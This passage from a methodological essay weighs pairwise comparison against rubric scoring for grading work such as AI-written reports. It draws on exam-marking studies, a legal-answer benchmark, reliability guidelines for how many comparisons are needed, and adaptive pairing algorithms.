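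Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, ran a larger test on history exams. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin took 60 answers to each of three questions. Between 12 and 15 examiners per question compared answers in random pairs and also ranked all 60 with the help of a few reference answers. Smaller teams had already marked the same answers in a parallel study. For the comparisons and rankings, senior examiners replaced the mark scheme with a one-page diagram of the qualities of a good answer. When all the examiners' judgements were pooled, the scores from marking, ranking and comparison each had an average correlation of 0.56 to 0.58 with the pupils' marks on another history paper.

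Holmes and colleagues then discarded comparisons at random to see how few were needed. On one question, 4.2 comparisons per answer predicted scores on the other paper as well as a single mark did, and 5 predicted them as well as two marks. At five minutes per comparison, shared between two answers, that is 10.5 and 12.5 minutes per answer. They estimated that marking took about 15 minutes per answer, or 30 for two marks, and concluded that comparison was much more efficient than double marking.

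However, nobody had timed the marking. Holmes and colleagues assumed it took about as long as ranking, and their figure for ranking came from examiners' own estimates, which ranged from 4 to 40 hours for the set. If a mark took just over six minutes, marking each answer twice would take no longer than making five comparisons per answer. Planning for only five comparisons is also risky, because the Bradley–Terry model was close to failing with so few, and Holmes and colleagues say that a real exercise would need a safety margin.

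Recorded times may also be unreliable. Among Walland and Benton's examiners, the median time per comparison ranged from 38 seconds to six and a half minutes. Benton and Gallacher mention a blog post reporting an average of 23 seconds per comparison of GCSE essays. At that pace, a judge comparing essays as long as Benton and Gallacher's would have to read almost 3,000 words a minute. Experts who compare very quickly may be working from memory or not reading the items.

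### How fast a comparison has to be

Scoring is sure to do at least as well as comparing only if people score as accurately as they compare. In that case, scores contain everything a comparison does and more, because anyone who has scored two items can work out which is better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) make this point in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* and checked the assumption with seven small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers. Some gave a number for every item, and the others saw items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number.

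They then used the numbers to order the items and counted mistakes. Direct comparison was faster and produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. The difference in errors was large for distances between American cities, where 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers. It was smaller for the number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph (40% against 46%). In two tasks with no correct answer, rating advertising slogans and search results, they counted disagreements between workers instead.

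Differences in severity between workers cannot explain the 46%, because both numbers in a pair came from the same worker. These workers were bad at estimating distances. Benton and Gallacher's examiners, by contrast, had a mark scheme and long practice with marking, and their marks ordered essays about as well as direct comparisons did. Whether graders have a scale they know how to use may matter more than any general human talent for comparison.

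More accurate judgements do not guarantee more accurate final scores, because each comparison records only which item won. Shah and colleagues proved that if graders make n judgements, spread evenly over d items, the average squared error of the final scores is proportional to d/n with either method, so doubling the number of judgements halves the error. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how far apart the items are, but not on the number of items or judgements. A longer treatment, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reaches the same conclusion.

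The theorem's lower and upper bounds on the error of comparison are too far apart to settle a practical choice. Even at their tightest, they are 0.0002 and 80 times the noise variance of one comparison, multiplied by d/n. The theorem guarantees that comparison has the smaller error only if the noise variance of a score is at least 80 times that of a comparison.

A rougher calculation gives a more useful figure. In Bramley's equations for a grader's impressions, let σ² be the variance of the random error and τ² the variance of severity between graders. If one random grader gives each score, and if the compared items are close in quality and follow Thurstone's law, then

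error variance with scoring = (σ² + τ²) × d / n

error variance with comparison = 1.57 × σ² × d / n

The factor of 1.57 (π/2) arises because a comparison records only which item won, not by how much. For the same number of judgements, comparison gives better scores if τ² is more than 0.57σ², which means that the standard deviation of severity between graders is more than about three-quarters that of one grader's random errors. Adjusting rubric scores for severity removes most of τ², and rubric scoring is then better for the same grading time unless a comparison takes less than 64% as long as a score. That limit falls to roughly 40% for random pairs from a set with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, because many of those pairs are so unevenly matched that comparing them adds little information.

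| Study | Minutes per comparison | Minutes per score | Comparison time as a share of scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benton and Gallacher | 3.5 | 7 | 50% |
| Walland and Benton, full marks | 3.65 | 8.92 | 41% |
| Walland and Benton, levels-only marks | 3.65 | 3.13 | 117% |
| Steedle and Ferrara | 1.57 | 1.98 | 79% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.92 | 4.73 | 41% |

The two essay experiments fit this pattern. Adjusted marks were more efficient than comparison when a comparison took half as long as a mark. Full marks and comparison were about equally efficient when a comparison took 41% as long as a mark, and levels-only marks did better than comparison when it took 117% as long. The calculation assumes that graders read as carefully when comparing as when scoring and that they agree on what quality is, so its match with the experiments may be partly luck. It does explain why comparison looks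 more efficient against a slow, detailed rubric than against a quick one.

### A test on AI-written legal work

*JudgmentBench* is closer to the supervisor's problem, because its items are answers from an AI system and its graders are experts. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as listing the objections to a subpoena. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric or compared all three pairs. In total, 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The researchers tested whether each method could recover the intended order of the three levels.

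Comparison ranked the answers much more accurately than rubric scoring did. Its pooled results had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the rubrics. A single comparison favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time, while one lawyer's rubric scores put a pair in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes.

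The rank correlations exaggerate the difference between the methods. With only three levels and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5. Each correlation also pools the judgements of about 17 lawyers per pair of levels on each task, which magnifies a small difference in accuracy. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the time. The actual pooled results were similar, with 91% of pairs in the right order under comparison and 57% under the rubrics. A supervisor who can get only one or two judgements of each pair should expect a difference nearer to the 13 percentage points between single judgements.

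The time saving also depends on having three answers. Three answers form three pairs, so both methods needed the same number of judgements. For 100 reports, the supervisor might need 1,000 comparisons, which would take 32 hours at the lawyers' pace. Scoring every report once would take eight hours, so she could have each one scored four times in the same time. But these times exclude writing the rubrics, and every legal task needed its own.

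Yang and colleagues did not adjust the rubric scores for how harsh each lawyer was. That adjustment helped the GCSE marks, but it probably would have done little to improve these scores. Each lawyer who scored a task scored all three levels of it, so a harsh lawyer lowered all three scores.

The rubrics barely separated the quality levels being tested, so averaging more scores cannot help much. To create the three levels, Yang and colleagues told the model to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The rubrics came from an existing collection and gave points for particular elements of an answer. One had only two criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared answers at different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the results were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than good ones in 13.3% of cases and fewer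 in 11.1%.

The preparation may also have favored comparison. To confirm that the levels were distinguishable, Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compare pairs of answers from adjacent levels. It chose the higher-level answer in 69 of 100 cases for one pair of levels and 67 of 100 for the other. They describe no similar check using rubric scores.

Length is a more serious problem. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer could have been right almost every time by choosing the longer answer. Yang and colleagues tested this by generating versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones. When twelve of the lawyers rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs with these longer versions, the excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

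If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of comparisons between answers of equal length. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, though length may have affected the rubric scores too. On that assumption, about two-thirds of comparison's advantage over chance is linked to length. Yang and colleagues note that some of this could be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis may cover more points. The rewritten answers may also have differed in other ways. But the timings suggest that lawyers used length as a shortcut. In half of the original comparisons, the two answers differed by about 600 words or more. A lawyer who reads 300 words a minute reads fewer than 600 in 1.92 minutes, so many must have skimmed or relied on an earlier look at the same answer.

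All eight model graders that Yang and colleagues tried also recovered the intended order better by comparing than by scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 89.0% of comparisons and 46.5% of pairs scored with the rubrics. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%. GPT-5.4 fell below chance with the rubrics partly because they subtract points for faults, and it found more faults in the better answers. Without the deductions, its average score was higher for the excellent level than for the intermediate level in 83% of tasks, up from 37%.

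*JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence that an expert-written rubric can miss differences that matter and that comparison can detect some of them. It is weaker evidence that comparison would outperform a rubric written to capture those differences. A supervisor who already has a rubric could run a similar test by making a few good reports worse in ways she cares about, without changing their length, and checking whether their scores fall.

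### Conditions that favour each method

Comparison saves time on deciding but not on reading. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight people on short captions and found no significant saving, apparently because they had to read twice as much for each comparison. The extra reading matters more for long items. If a safety report takes ten minutes to read and five to score, an expert seeing two new reports needs at least 20 minutes to compare them, against 15 to score one. Experts may remember reports they have already read, but it would take all five a total of 83 hours to read all 100 reports once. If they finish comparisons in three minutes, they are probably skimming. Comparison suits items that people can take in quickly but would need a long time to score, such as images or short answers with many criteria.

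Comparison helps more when the criteria are vague. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by scoring and by comparing. For every aspect of the paintings, they agreed with each other more when comparing. The gain was largest for overall quality and for *yijing*, roughly the mood or artistic conception of a work, and smallest for the use of colour. Judges can agree and still be wrong, as the lawyers' apparent taste for long answers shows, but they struggle to score consistently when nobody can say what earns a point. If the supervisor can list what a sound safety report must contain, she has much less to gain from comparison.

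The number of graders matters mainly because adjusting for a grader's severity requires enough scores from that grader to estimate it. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, an estimate of severity based on 30 randomly assigned reports has an error of about half a point, while one based on five has an error of about 1.3 points. A few experts who each grade many reports can therefore use a rubric and have their scores adjusted afterwards. Comparison is safer with a large crowd who each grade a handful, because it doesn't require estimating severity. It also helps more when graders differ widely in severity and haven't been trained to a common standard.

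One good grader can do better than a group of graders. In the GCSE data, the senior examiner responsible for the exam paper marked every essay once, and those marks correlated with the pupils' other results at 0.608 and 0.692. Both correlations were higher than those the 16 examiners achieved with random comparison.

Besides the grading itself, rubrics take time to write and graders need training to use them. Comparison needs preparation too. Holmes and colleagues gave their examiners a full day of training. In Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Research Matters 33* (2022), examiners who had tried comparison and ranking wanted more help with judging work as a whole and reassurance that the methods were fair.

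The supervisor would learn more from a small trial than from any general rule. Shah and colleagues recommend starting with a few items whose true values are known. She could prepare ten reports with a known number of planted errors, have her experts score some and compare others, and record how long each judgement takes and whether it is right.

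## How many comparisons are needed

Published guidelines for 100 reports range from 500 comparisons to more than 2,000. At three and a half minutes per comparison, that is 29 to 120 hours of expert time. The guidelines conflict less than they seem to, because they use different reliability targets and different ways of counting comparisons.

### Two ways of counting

People use "comparisons per item" for two numbers. One is the total number of comparisons divided by the number of items, which the supervisor can multiply by the number of items to work out how many comparisons to collect. The other is the average number of comparisons in which an item appears, which is twice as large. For the supervisor's 1,000 comparisons of 100 reports, the two numbers are 10 and 20. "Comparisons per item" should mean the second number, since it determines how precise each score is.

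The most recent advice, from Kinnear and colleagues, is easy to misread because it counts comparisons in two ways. Their abstract says that ten comparisons per item are generally sufficient, meaning that the total number of comparisons should be ten times the number of items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about 20 comparisons, and the full text recommends at least 20 per item. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a blog post from a company that sells judging software, gives the advice as "as few as 10 comparisons per item" and contrasts it with an older figure of 26 to 37, which counts appearances. A customer who planned for each of 100 reports to appear ten times would collect 500 comparisons, half the 1,000 that the research supports. The post also applies the advice to adaptive pairing, although Kinnear and colleagues left adaptive exercises out of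 this part of their analysis.

Kinnear and colleagues confuse the two counts in one place. For new kinds of material, where they also want a split-halves check, they recommend 20 comparisons per item but describe this as multiplying the number of items by 20, which would give 40 per item. Forty is the safer reading, because each half of the graders would then supply the usual 20.

### What the guidelines rest on

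The first guidelines came from experience. In 2015 Wheadon, writing on the blog of the platform No More Marking, suggested making five times as many comparisons as there are scripts, which gives 10 comparisons per script. A year later Bisson and colleagues suggested making at least ten times as many comparisons as there are scripts.

In 2019, Verhavert and colleagues published the first guideline drawn from a large collection of results. They analysed 49 educational assessments from a single judging platform, each with 6 to 1,089 items and 4 to 127 graders. Of the features that Kinnear and colleagues summarise from that study, only the number of comparisons per item was significantly related to the SSR. Verhavert and colleagues concluded that an SSR of 0.70 requires 10 to 14 comparisons per item and an SSR of 0.90 requires 26 to 37.

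Crompvoets and colleagues asked how many comparisons it takes before the SSR itself can be trusted. In their simulations, they looked for the point at which the SSR would rarely be more than 0.10 below the true reliability:

| Number of items | True variance 0.5 | True variance 1 | True variance 1.59 | True variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 27 | 23 | 25 |
| 30 | 32 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
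| 100 | 28 | 19 | 18 | 17 |

The guideline of 41 comparisons per item from Crompvoets and colleagues covers the worst case in the table, a set of 20 items of very similar quality. They chose it because nobody knows the true variance in advance. But a supervisor knows how many reports she has, and for 100 reports the same test requires only 17 to 28 comparisons per report. A stricter margin of 0.05 raises that to between 25 and 45. Crompvoets and colleagues also accept that scores may be reliable enough with fewer than 41, but they object that the SSR could not establish this.

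Kinnear and colleagues based their advice on 64 exercises without adaptive pairing. Those with at least 20 comparisons per item tended to have an SSR above 0.8 and split-halves reliability above 0.7. The evidence for a threshold at exactly 20 is thin. Exercises with 20 to 37 comparisons per item did not have significantly higher SSRs than those with fewer than 20, though the difference was close to significant (p = 0.051). The group with 20 or more also includes exercises with hundreds of comparisons per item, which raise the group's overall reliability.

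The regression in the same paper gives a better estimate of reliability at 20 comparisons per item. It predicts an SSR of about 0.85 but a split-halves reliability of only about 0.65, which does not reach 0.70 until about 40 comparisons per item. The Spearman–Brown correction raises the 0.65 to 0.79, so 20 is a reasonable starting point for scores that pool all the graders. It does not guarantee reliable scores, because the number of comparisons per item explained only 28% of the variation in SSR between exercises.

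| Guideline | Comparisons per item | Total for 100 items | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheadon | 10 | 500 | a workable scale, from experience |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 10–14 | 500–700 | SSR of 0.70 |
| Bisson and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | a workable scale, from experience |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | SSR of 0.80 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 | SSR of 0.90 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | 41 | 2,050 | an SSR close to the true reliability |

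### A planning rule for random pairs

The supervisor can estimate a number for her own reports from p(1 − p), the information in each comparison. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reports' true scores in logits, and let I be the average information in a comparison of two reports picked at random. A report that appears in n comparisons collects about n × I units of information, so the error variance of its score is about 1 / (n × I) and the reliability is

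R = σ² / (σ² + 1 / (n × I))

Solving for n gives the planning rule:

n = R / ((1 − R) × σ² × I)

Suppose the true scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The gap between two random reports then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 logits. Averaging p(1 − p) over all such gaps gives I = 0.18. For a reliability of 0.80, the rule gives 0.8 / (0.2 × 1 × 0.18), or about 22 comparisons per item. If the standard deviation is 2 logits, I falls to 0.12 and σ² rises to 4, so the rule gives 0.8 / (0.2 × 4 × 0.12), or about 8 comparisons per item.

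| True spread (standard deviation, logits) | Average information | For reliability 0.70 | For 0.80 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 42 | 71 | 160 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 13 | 22 | 50 |
| 1.26 | 0.16 | 9 | 16 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 5 | 8 | 19 |

Similar items need many more comparisons, even though each comparison between them is more informative. Reducing the spread from 2 logits to 1 raises the information per comparison by half but cuts the true variance to a quarter, so the same error makes the ranking much less reliable. This matters for AI outputs because a hundred reports from one system, given the same instructions, may differ much less than a hundred essays from a mixed school year.

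The row for 1.26 logits corresponds to a variance of 1.59, which Crompvoets and colleagues took from a real set of student essays. Its three figures, 9, 16 and 35, are close to the guidelines for reliabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, so those guidelines differ mostly because they target different reliabilities.

The rule underestimates the number of comparisons needed for two reasons. It treats the opponents' scores as known, when they are estimates too, and it ignores that the best and worst reports have fewer close opponents, so their comparisons provide less information. The shortfall is small at a spread of 1 logit but perhaps a third at 2 logits, where a careful supervisor would plan for 11 comparisons per item instead of 8.

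The rule does not depend on the number of reports. Kinnear and colleagues worry about this for very large sets, because 20 comparisons per item cover about 20% of the possible pairs among 100 items but only 2% among 1,000. The simulations are somewhat reassuring for sets of up to 100 items, since larger sets generally needed no more comparisons per item than small ones. Nobody has yet properly checked whether this holds for thousands of items.

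### Finding the spread

The rule requires σ, which the supervisor doesn't know before she starts, but she can run a first round and scale up from its SSR. Under the rule, R / (1 − R) grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. If 10 comparisons per item give an SSR of 0.70, the ratio is 2.33. A reliability of 0.80 needs a ratio of 4, so she should plan for 10 × 4 / 2.33, or about 17 comparisons per item in total.

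One secondary school's results roughly fit this rule. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Compare the marking* reports that teachers made five judgements per script on an essay task, with a reliability of 0.70, and eight per script on a poetry task, with a reliability of 0.85. Each judgement involves two scripts, so these figures correspond to 10 and 16 comparisons per item. The rule would predict a rise from 0.70 to 0.79. A wider spread of quality in the poetry work may explain the rest of the increase.

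An SSR from a short first round is uncertain, which is a reason to add a margin. It is also a reason to set the size of the second round once and complete it, rather than watch the SSR continuously and stop as soon as it reaches the target, as RM Compare suggests. The SSR moves up and down as results come in, so a supervisor who stops at the first good reading will tend to stop when it is too high by chance.

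### A budget for 100 items

The following times assume 3.5 minutes per comparison and about 7 minutes per mark, as Benton and Gallacher reported for school essays. The reliabilities come from the planning rule, so they are slightly too high.

| Plan | Judgements | Hours | Reliability if spread is 1 logit | Reliability if spread is 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark per item | 100 | 11.7 | – | – |
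| Two marks per item | 200 | 23.3 | – | – |
| 10 comparisons per item | 500 | 29.2 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 20 comparisons per item | 1,000 | 58.3 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 37 comparisons per item | 1,850 | 107.9 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| All pairs (99 per item) | 4,950 | 288.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If five experts share the work, 20 comparisons per item would take each of them nearly 12 hours, and judging every pair would take each about 58 hours. Even the shortest comparison plan takes longer than marking everything twice. Ten comparisons per item may be enough if the reports differ widely, and following the guideline of 41 would then waste a good deal of expert time. If the reports are similar, more than a third of the variation in scores will be error with only 10 comparisons per item.

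### Diminishing returns

Walland and Benton measured how quickly the benefit of extra comparisons falls off. They removed comparisons one at a time from their data on 150 exam essays, keeping the number per essay as even as possible, and recalculated the scores at each stage. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

| Comparisons per essay | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Planning rule, spread of 1.5 logits | Correlation with another essay |
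|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 37 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 73 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 18.7 | 85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Going from 4 to 8 comparisons per essay took 19 hours and raised the correlation with the pupils' other essay from 0.61 to 0.69, while going from 12 to 18.7 took 30 hours and raised it only from 0.72 to 0.74. Reliability kept rising after the correlation had nearly levelled off, because an essay from another exam also reflects its topic and how the pupil performed that day, and more comparisons can't remove those effects. A supervisor who wants to predict how well a system will write its next report may soon gain little from more comparisons.

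The planning rule matches these results well from about 12 comparisons per essay if the true spread is 1.5 logits, a value chosen to fit the data. With only four comparisons per essay, its predictions are far too optimistic, because some essays will have won or lost every time and their opponents' scores are almost as uncertain. Small exercises therefore perform worse than the rule predicts, and the first few comparisons per item are of little use unless the supervisor collects more.

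### Who is grading

Graders' expertise affects how many comparisons are needed because it changes the spread of the scores. A gap in logits measures how consistently graders prefer one item to another. Suppose experts pick the better of two reports four times out of five, and novices pick it two times out of three. The gap is 1.39 logits on the experts' scale and 0.69 on the novices', although the reports are the same. If every gap halves, a spread of 2 logits becomes 1, and the rule requires 22 comparisons per item instead of 8 for a reliability of 0.80. Even if novices valued the same things as experts, they would be worth using only if they cost at most just over a third as much per comparison.

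In the 2019 meta-analysis, exercises with expert or peer graders were more likely than those with novices to reach a plateau, where a lot of extra effort raises reliability only slightly. We would expect this from the rule if experts are more consistent.

Disagreement about what counts as good has a similar effect. Among the exercises that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, three had an SSR below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. Members of the public tasted cold-brew coffee in one, ice cream in another and pizza in the third. If half the tasters like bitter coffee and half like sweet, both kinds win about half of their comparisons and end up with nearly the same score. More tasters would make those scores more precise, but the scores still wouldn't help anyone choose a coffee for a particular person. The SSR would also be low if the products were similar, so differences in taste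 may not be the whole explanation.

Kinnear and colleagues found that the number of graders made no significant difference once they had allowed for the numbers of items and comparisons. They still repeat Bisson and colleagues' recommendation to use at least ten, so that the scores reflect a collective view. With a larger group, discarding one grader's comparisons also removes a smaller share of the data. Walland and Benton discarded all the comparisons made by one of their 15 examiners, whose choices fitted badly with the rest, and the number of comparisons per essay fell from 20 to 18.7. If the supervisor had to discard the comparisons of one of her five experts, 20 per item would fall to 16, so she would need to collect 1,250 comparisons to be sure of keeping 1,000.

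### What the scores are for

All of these figures assume that the supervisor wants a score for every report. If she only wants to know which of two AI systems writes better reports, she can give both systems the same tasks, have an expert compare the two reports on each task, and count wins. She needs no score for any single report. The number of tasks depends on how often the better system wins. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for a proportion gives:

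| Better system's share of wins | Tasks, each compared once | Hours at 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 194 | 11.3 |
| 55% | about 780 | 46 |

Judging systems on new tasks is more informative than repeating judgements on old ones, because a system may happen to do well on a particular task. A clear difference between systems takes few comparisons to detect, but a slight one can take as much work as scoring a whole batch of reports.

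Picking the best report from a batch needs a different plan, because the order of the weaker reports doesn't matter. The supervisor could start with 10 comparisons per report, keep the top 20 and compare every pair of those once. That takes 500 + 190 = 690 comparisons, or about 40 hours, and each finalist appears in about 29 of them. With a true spread of 1 logit, the chance that the first round eliminates the best report is a little under 10%.

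Identifying the single best report with confidence is much harder. In a set of 100 with that spread, the best is on average only about 0.36 logits ahead of the second best and would beat it 59% of the time. Separating those two reliably would take around 240 direct comparisons, and five experts cannot give 240 independent opinions on one pair. So the supervisor should usually settle for a report near the top. The two-round plan already saves effort by using early results to choose later pairs, and adaptive pairing extends this to every comparison.

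## How adaptive pairing chooses the next pair

Random pairing uses many comparisons on pairs whose winner is obvious. If the supervisor's 100 reports have a spread of 2 logits, software that always paired evenly matched reports would need only about half as many comparisons. It would save a little over a quarter of them at a spread of 1 logit and about two-thirds at 3 logits. These are upper limits that no real exercise can reach, because the software would need the reports' scores before the experts had compared any.

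Adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ) uses provisional scores to choose the next pair. Pollitt took the idea from computerised adaptive tests, which estimate a student's ability after each answer and choose the next question to match. These tests can be as accurate as non-adaptive tests with half as many questions or fewer, and Pollitt and his co-workers expected adaptive pairing to reduce the number of comparisons by as much.

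### The original algorithm

Kimbell describes the version that Pollitt and a software company built for the e-scape project. It works in rounds, and each round ends once every item has been in at least one more comparison.

1. In the first round, the software pairs items at random and gives each winner a point.
2. In the next three rounds, it pairs items that have the same number of points. Chess players call this a Swiss tournament.
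3. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the results so far and looks for pairs whose scores are about 0.67 logits apart.
4. After each further round, it recalculates the scores and chooses new pairs, until the exercise meets its stopping conditions.

With 100 reports, the first round leaves 50 winners and 50 losers. The second round pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, after which 25 reports have two points, 50 have one and 25 have none. After four rounds and 200 comparisons, about 6 reports have four points, 25 have three, 38 have two, 25 have one and 6 have none. These bands give the model a rough starting point.

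Two items 0.67 logits apart, where the odds are about 2 to 1 that the higher-rated one wins, give 90% of the maximum information. Graders in earlier phases of the project had found such pairs acceptable to judge. The company that now runs the algorithm has since widened the gap. The software also keeps the number of comparisons per item roughly equal, balances how often each grader sees the same item, and never shows a grader the same pair twice. Without these limits, one grader's opinion of an item could count many times.

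### The first large trials

The main e-scape trial, in 2009, covered 357 design and technology portfolios from 17 schools. Each portfolio recorded seven hours of work on the same task, in drawings, photographs, video, sound and text. Twenty-eight graders, most of them teachers from those schools, made 3,416 comparisons, under 6% of the possible pairs. Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95 after 17 rounds.

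The 6% is low mostly because there were so many portfolios. Each one appeared in about 19 comparisons, almost the same as the 20 that Kinnear and colleagues now recommend when pairing is not adaptive. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits. If that was the true spread, the planning rule gives a reliability of 0.94 for 19 random comparisons per portfolio. The rule overestimates reliability when the spread is that wide, so adaptive pairing may well have helped, but the trial had no group with random pairs to test this.

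The pairs also seem to have been less even than Pollitt intended. The typical standard error was 0.67 logits, which happens to equal the intended gap. That corresponds to about 2.2 units of information per portfolio, or 0.12 per comparison. Pairs at the intended gap would have given 0.22 per comparison. The random and Swiss rounds must account for some of the shortfall, and the best and worst portfolios had few close opponents.

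Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method for the exam board AQA on 564 geography essays, all answering the same question about managing river floods. Twenty-three teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons, which covered 2.2% of the possible pairs and averaged about 12.5 comparisons per essay. The SSR passed 0.9 after seven rounds and ended at 0.97. Later researchers challenged both the 0.97 and the 0.95 from e-scape, because adaptive pairing can itself raise the SSR.

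The essays' scores correlated at only 0.63 with their original exam marks. Inconsistent marking may partly explain this, since different markers' scores correlated at just 0.59 on a similar question. Either way, the trial gives little outside evidence that the ranking was as good as 0.97 suggests.

After three Swiss rounds, the AQA trial used chaining, which kept one essay from each comparison for the next so that the grader had only one new essay to read. The median comparison took 133 seconds. For reports that take ten minutes to read, chaining could save almost half the reading. However, an expert who has just rejected a report may carry that opinion into the next comparison.

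Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that 60 graders, working nearly 15 hours each, could judge one essay from each of about 23,000 candidates. That allows only about two comparisons per essay. At the trial's rate of 12.5 comparisons per essay, each grader would need almost 90 hours.

### Savings against known true scores

We can't tell from either trial how much adaptive pairing saved. Researchers can measure the saving in simulations, because they know the true scores and can run random and adaptive pairing on the same items.

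Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, designed a pairing rule that accounts for uncertainty in an item's score. The software picks the item with the largest standard error, then chooses an opponent at random, favouring items with similar scores. Suppose report 37 has a score of 1 and a standard error of 0.8. The software is then 61% as likely to pick an opponent with a score of 1.8 as one with a score of 1. Once the standard error falls to 0.4, it is only 14% as likely. Pairs are therefore fairly random at first and become more closely matched as standard errors fall. The rule ignores uncertainty about the opponent's score, which may be just as large.

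In their simulations, this rule produced smaller standard errors than random pairing with the same number of comparisons, but its scores were hardly any closer to the true values. The two methods also had similar reliability and ranked the items about equally well.

A later study, *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022), found a small benefit from the same rule. It simulated graders for two real sets of 141 and 150 essays, treating the essays' scores from earlier comparison exercises as their true scores. Adaptive pairing raised the true reliability, the squared correlation between estimated and true scores, by 0.02 to 0.03 over random pairing.

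At a reliability of about 0.80, a gain of that size reduces the comparisons needed by 12% to 18%. The supervisor could make 820 to 880 comparisons instead of 1,000, saving 7 to 10 hours at 3.5 minutes per comparison. With perfectly even pairs, the saving would have been about 30% for one set of essays and 45% for the other, so the software achieved less than half of the theoretical maximum.

### Starting with a prediction

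At the start, adaptive pairing has no earlier results to guide its choice of pairs, which researchers call the cold-start problem. A weak report that happens to be paired with other weak reports may win its first few comparisons and get a high provisional score. The software then matches it with a strong report, whose easy win gives the model little information.

The 2022 study tried to solve it by analysing the texts before anyone had judged them. Software turned each essay into a list of numbers representing its words and their meaning, and the first pairs were essays with similar lists. As results came in, the pairing gradually relied more on the provisional scores. With the best version of this method, the first set of essays reached a true reliability of 0.80 after 14 comparisons per essay, compared with 16 for random pairs. The second set needed three fewer comparisons per essay than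 with random pairs. The method saved 141 comparisons on one set and 225 on the other, or about 8 and 13 hours at 3.5 minutes per comparison.

But ordinary adaptive pairing had nearly the same true reliability, so the text analysis seems to have saved little. Its clearer benefit was a more accurate SSR. Similar texts can also differ in quality, and similarity between the supervisor's reports might mostly reflect which industrial process each report covers.

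Predicting the scores themselves looks more promising. *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays* (De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 simulation that did this. The researchers trained a language model on essays from other assignments that graders had compared, then used it to predict scores for the new essays. A Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model started from these predictions and revised them after each comparison. This cut the number of comparisons needed for a reliability of 0.70 by 15% to 41%.

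The gain depends on how accurate the predictions are. A predicted score with a typical error of 1 logit provides one unit of information, as much as four comparisons between evenly matched items. But if the language model overrates long reports, their final scores will also be too high until the experts have made enough comparisons to outweigh the error. The supervisor would also need similar reports that experts had already graded.

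### Comparing with reference items

Computerised tests have another advantage over ACJ. Their developers measure the difficulty of each question on several hundred students beforehand, so a student's ability is the only unknown. In ACJ, both items in a pair have provisional scores, and an error in one can distort the other.

Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, copied the tests more closely. Graders first compare a set of reference items in random pairs, and the software fixes those items' scores. Graders then compare each new item with a reference item from the middle of the scale. The software estimates the new item's score, picks the reference item whose score is closest to that estimate for the next comparison, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough.

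In simulations with 200 reference items and 20 new ones, a new item typically reached a reliability of 0.90 after about 13 comparisons, while random pairing took 20. Twenty comparisons with reference items also gave scores about as accurate as 37 random comparisons did, a much larger gain than in the other simulations.

However, the simulation favoured the new method in two ways. It used the exact true scores of the reference items, which no real exercise could provide. The new items also had an unusually wide spread of 3.15 logits, and random pairing is especially wasteful for items at the extremes.

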